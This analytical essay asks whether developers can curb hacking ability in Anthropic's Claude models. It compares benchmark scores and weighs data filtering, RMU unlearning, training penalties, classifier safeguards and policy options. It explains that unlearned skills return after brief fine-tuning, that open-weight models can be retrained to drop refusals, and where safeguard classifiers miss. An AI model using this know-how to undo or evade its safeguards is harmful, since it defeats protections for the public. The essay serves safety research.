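The coding scores rose. The results on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The other figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), a Chinese translation of the model's system card. The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that Opus 4.7 closed.

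| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% | 45% |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 65.8% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 46% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% | None |
| Firefox 147, partial control or better | 22.8% | 45.2% | 84.0% | 37% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72.4% | Under 1% |

Opus 4.7 closed almost half of the gap on both programming tests but none of it on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw. In the Firefox test, however, it gained partial control about twice as often as Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.8 system card gives Opus 4.7 a lower rate on that test, 35.2%, but this is still well above Opus 4.6's rate. Whatever Anthropic did, it didn't hold back the early part of exploit development. Full exploits stayed rare, at 3 in 250 trials compared with 2 for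 Opus 4.6.

Anthropic says very little about how it tried to reduce cyber ability. In the system card, the company adds only that it expected similar cyber ability given that effort. It doesn't say whether it filtered data, dropped certain tasks or penalized success at them.

### Did the intervention keep the score flat?

CyberGym still had tasks that separate strong models, so a flat score on it is informative. Anthropic reports 78.8% for Opus 4.8, which came out six weeks after Opus 4.7, and 83.1% for Mythos Preview.

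Refusals are also an unlikely explanation. Opus 4.7 scored its 73.1% with the external safeguards off, and it scored 7.1% with them on. The model could still have refused by itself, but it doesn't seem more reluctant than Opus 4.6. In about 700 ambiguous exchanges, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 was more inclined to believe a user's stated purpose. When a user asked for a harmless script that looked like malware, for a conference talk, Opus 4.6 declined and Opus 4.7 wrote it.

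With 1,507 tasks, the difference between the two models has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true change was probably small, between a 4-point fall and a 2-point gain.

The effect of test conditions is harder to rule out. Anthropic first scored Opus 4.6 at 67%, then raised the score to 74% after changing the settings of its testing software. That adjustment was larger than any plausible difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic also ran the cyber tests with extended thinking off, though the models had a tool for taking notes as they reasoned. It says Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort settings, which makes it more reliable on hard problems. If the coding tests had thinking on, they would have shown an improvement that the cyber tests partly missed.

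The coding gains might also not have carried over to CyberGym anyway, since models tuned for SWE-bench did very badly on it in 2025. But the scores of neighboring models make this less likely. CyberGym scores rose by about 16 points with Opus 4.6 (from 51% to 67%, before the change of settings), fell by one with Opus 4.7, and rose by almost six with Opus 4.8. A general slowdown doesn't explain the drop, because Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the trend line of Anthropic's index of general ability, as thezvi notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

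An outside test by AISI also supports this. On a simulated company network, a checkpoint of Opus 4.7 completed fewer steps of an attack than Opus 4.6 had. In its best attempt, Opus 4.7 completed steps that would take a human expert about 5 hours, while the whole attack would take more than 10. AISI called these results a lower bound because the model might have finished with more tokens or attempts.

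The intervention is the best available explanation for the flat CyberGym score. But Anthropic has not published results for a copy of the model trained without the intervention, and only that comparison could show how much it lowered the score.

Any effect was short-lived. Opus 4.8 produced full exploits in 8.8% of the Firefox trials, up from 1.2% for Opus 4.7, and its average on ExploitBench rose from 3.66 flags to 5.45. The exception was OSS-Fuzz, where the two models performed about equally and Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets, a grade Opus 4.8 never reached.

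Anthropic says that it left cyber tasks out of training for Opus 4.8, but it does not say whether it repeated its efforts to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7. If it did, general progress overcame those efforts within six weeks, as the byproduct view would predict. If it did not, some of the increase may be ability that Opus 4.7 would have had without the intervention.

While training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic later made a similar attempt to limit skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimizing the low-level code that runs on AI chips. According to Help Net Security, the company claims that these skills ended up roughly level with those of Opus 5.5, while related abilities such as agentic coding were unaffected. Optimizing such code is a specialized kind of programming, so if the claim is right, a developer can limit one branch of programming without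 visible damage to the rest. Hacking may be harder to limit because it draws on more branches, including debugging, system administration and knowledge of how programs use memory.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering keeps selected material out of a model's training text. A developer usually trains a small classifier on examples of wanted and unwanted documents, uses it to score every document, and removes those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the dangerous text but also more of the harmless text.

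The main difficulty is that a filter for security writing will miss much of the text that teaches hacking, because programmers produce that text in their ordinary work. The amount of text is less of a problem, since security writing made up only 0.6% of the web collection that Suryanto and colleagues filtered.

| Text | What a programmer learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Write-up of a browser exploit | Little for everyday work | A complete method |
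| Public notice of a vulnerability | Which version to install | Which versions to attack |
| Code change that limits a record count | How to repair the overflow | Where the old version overflows |
| Manual chapter on integer arithmetic | When a product wraps around | Which inputs to try |

A developer can remove the exploit write-up with little harm to programming ability. The code change is much harder to handle. In the earlier example of the undersized buffer, a reader can also learn from the one-line repair how to attack every copy without it, but a model that never saw such changes would be worse at maintaining C programs. Removing the manual chapter would do even more damage to programming, and a model could still work out the rule by running code.

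Biology is a more favorable case, because ordinary work rarely requires reading about how to make a pathogen more dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

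However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This limitation matters more for hacking, because an agent with web access can read vulnerability notices, and the target's own code contains most of the facts needed to find a flaw. Filtering works best against knowledge that is rare and hard to reconstruct, such as the details of escaping a particular sandbox.

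More precise filtering of training data could reduce the damage to programming skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering individual tokens worked better than dropping whole documents for removing medical knowledge from models. Applied to code, token filtering could remove a paragraph about exploiting a bug and keep the repair beside it, but it wouldn't help where the repair itself reveals the bug.

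### Making a model forget

Unlearning changes a model after training, so a developer doesn't have to retrain it from scratch. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of unlearning in this field, a quiz called WMDP, along with an unlearning method called RMU.

RMU works on the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads, called activations. It needs one set of texts to forget and another to retain. For a text to forget, training pushes the activations at one layer of the model toward a random direction, so that later layers receive something close to noise. For a text to retain, training keeps the activations where they were. If h is the activation for a given text, h0 is its original value, u is the random direction and c is a fixed size, the method minimizes

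|h − c·u|² on texts to forget, plus α·|h − h0|² on texts to retain

The weight α sets how strongly the method protects the retained material. On a 7-billion-parameter model, RMU lowered the score on the cyber questions from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%. But the model also lost ordinary textbook knowledge of computer security, which defenders need.

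The formula also shows why code is a difficult case. Suppose the same function belongs in both sets, because it teaches repair as well as attack. The two terms then pull the same activation in different directions, and the value that minimizes their sum is

h = (c·u + α·h0) / (1 + α)

With α = 4, the result is 80% the original activation and 20% noise, so the model forgets little. With α = 0.25, it is 20% original and 80% noise, so the model can no longer use the function for attack or repair. No choice of α removes the attack and keeps the repair. Real models have many layers and can distinguish requests to attack from requests to repair, so the conflict isn't always this severe. But a method that uses texts to separate two skills needs texts that involve only one of them.

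WMDP also tests only whether a model can answer questions. A model that has forgotten the name of an attack may still be able to read a program, notice that it doesn't check the length of an input, and test what happens. Measuring any loss of hacking ability would therefore require tasks such as those in CyberGym or ExploitGym.

Even the forgotten facts may still be in the model. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that further training on only ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities in models treated with RMU. The models can't have relearned the forgotten subject from unrelated examples, so RMU had evidently hidden most of the knowledge rather than erased it. By contrast, the filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments withstood 300 million tokens of further training, although that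 result concerns biology and a different kind of model.

Penalizing a model during training for succeeding at security tasks has the same weakness. The simplest way for training to lower the success rate is to make the model stop early or pick poor approaches, which leaves the underlying skill intact. Its test scores would fall but could rise again after a little ordinary practice.

In Opus 4.7, Anthropic may have prevented some skills from ever forming, or it may have only suppressed them. A short period of retraining should bring back suppressed skills, while skills the model never acquired should take about as much training as teaching them normally would. Someone with access to the model could test this by training it briefly on a few security tasks and measuring how fast its CyberGym score rises. The system card's cyber chapter reports no such test.

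### Blocking use and what it costs

Safeguards have so far lowered test scores much more than any training intervention has. On CyberGym, they lowered Opus 4.7's score by 66 points and Opus 4.8's by almost 78, to 1.0%. In the Firefox test, both models scored zero with the safeguards on.

Anthropic's safeguards use classifiers that read the model's internal activations during a conversation. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into three categories. It blocks requests that hardly anyone makes for a good reason, such as building a computer worm. It also blocks what it calls high-risk dual use, which has some legitimate users but could cause great harm, such as writing exploits. By default, it allows work where legitimate use is common, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for an exemption.

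The CyberGym scores show that some defensive work falls on the blocked side of this boundary. The classifiers allow a model to search for a flaw but nearly always stop it from building the input that triggers the flaw, apparently because that step resembles exploit development. A maintainer who receives a bug report usually wants such an input to confirm that the bug is real.

Classifiers also interrupt people who have nothing to do with security. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 1,000 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags will be mistakes.

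In one coding evaluation, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of calls and Opus 5's flagged 5%. If flags fell at random, a ten-call task would run without a flag less than 1% of the time with Fable 5 and 60% with Opus 5. In practice, flags cluster on tasks that look like security work, so other tasks are more likely to run without a flag than these figures suggest. The difference between the models is still large enough to determine which one a programmer can use.

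Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, or binaries. This favors people who own the software they are checking, since they normally have its source. But the rule only roughly separates defenders from attackers, because anyone can get the source code of open-source projects, while a hospital that wants to check a device it bought may have only the binary.

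When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a cyber request, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead. Companies that build their own systems don't always have such a fallback. In its notes on the Opus 5.5 results, Anthropic says that the automation company Zapier tested Opus 5.5 without one and counted every intervention by the safeguards as a failure. The model's score on Zapier's office automation test was therefore lower than it would be in normal use.

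Anthropic has reduced these drawbacks over time. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If they are, and both models received the same kinds of requests, at least 60% of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks stopped harmless requests. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed that the new safeguards are as robust, and blocks would also fall if they missed more attacks.

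Safeguards can burden customers even when they don't block requests. Anthropic checks for patterns of misuse across many requests, which requires keeping records of them, so most customers have to accept 30 days of storage. The company is testing a version that runs the monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure, for firms that can't let anyone else store their data.

### Why safeguards can't protect open-weight models

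A classifier runs on the developer's servers, between the user and the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer, where the developer can't use a classifier, see requests or close accounts. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but its new owner can train it further to remove the refusals. Only limits on what the model learned have a chance of lasting, and unlearning has a poor record of creating them.

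If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, blocking a new ability in closed models protects the public from most misuse of it for only about that long. The time is useful if defenders spend it repairing software.

Developers of open-weight models may also rely on distilling closed ones. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale, and that the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data such copiers collected by 90 to 99%. If much of the progress in open-weight models comes from distillation, those techniques could lengthen their lag behind closed ones. The techniques would matter less if the developers can build their own security tasks.

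### What each view implies for policy

If hacking ability is a byproduct of general skill, rules about security training would achieve little and could give false reassurance. A developer could truthfully say it had trained a model on no security tasks and still release one that is very good at hacking. The remaining choices would be to limit who can use the strongest models or to slow general AI progress.

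Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, and tested new safeguards first on Opus 4.7, a less capable model. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Mythos Preview's system card, the classifiers on Mythos Preview blocked nothing because everyone with access was a trusted defender. Anthropic has since widened access through verification. Organizations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it without applying, through a product that scans their code for flaws.

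Limits on access have to cover any sufficiently good coding model, even one that nobody intended for security work. They also leave the model's developer to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank can easily prove what it does, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may have no employer or security certificate to show.

Others want to slow general progress, usually for reasons broader than hacking. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If hacking ability is a byproduct of general coding skill, such a pause would delay new hacking ability too. It would delay improvements in programming, medicine and software repair just as much, and it would work only if the leading developers in every country took part.

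If targeted training matters, governments and developers have an easier option. They could require disclosure of whether a model was trained on security tasks, roughly how many, and whether these included exploit development. Millidge's explanation of Mythos Preview, for example, would then no longer have to rely on the pattern of its benchmark scores. A developer could also publish results for two small models, one trained with the tasks and one without, which would be better evidence of the tasks' effect than any statement about intentions.

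Limits could then apply to the most dangerous tasks. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a limit of this kind when it left cyber tasks out of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that developers of open-weight models should filter pretraining data as one layer of defense. Rules requiring such limits would need a definition of a security task that separates reproducing a crash from exploiting it. They would also have to cover training data written by other models. Otherwise, a developer could teach one model to hack and pass the skill to the next through that data, without giving the second model any security tasks.

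On the mixed view, leaving out or removing security training delays cyber capability, mainly exploitation. The Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 results suggest that the delay can be short. It may still be worth the effort when programming isn't weakened, since several software updates are released in even a few months.

Defenders object to most of these restraints. They argue that the same ability repairs software, and that attackers will get it anyway. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla says that work with successive Claude models on Firefox "has left fewer, subtler bugs to find". An attacker who later downloads an equally good open-weight model can't use the flaws that defenders have already removed. OpenAI follows similar reasoning when it trains specialized models for security work and offers them to verified defenders. If this argument is right, holding back ability in all models would waste the months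 in which defenders have better tools than most attackers.

The argument is strongest for finding flaws in code that someone is ready to repair. It is weaker where repairs reach users slowly, as with routers and industrial equipment, because a published fix helps attackers for years. It also depends on maintainers being able to keep up with the reports, which have caused a lot of work for curl's maintainers.

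Developers could compromise by training models freely to find and repair flaws, while reserving exploit development for models with restricted access. Opus 5 comes close to this profile. Defenders would still lose something, because a working exploit is the clearest proof that a bug is dangerous. If a model can't write exploits, maintainers such as curl's have to separate the vulnerabilities from the ordinary bugs themselves.
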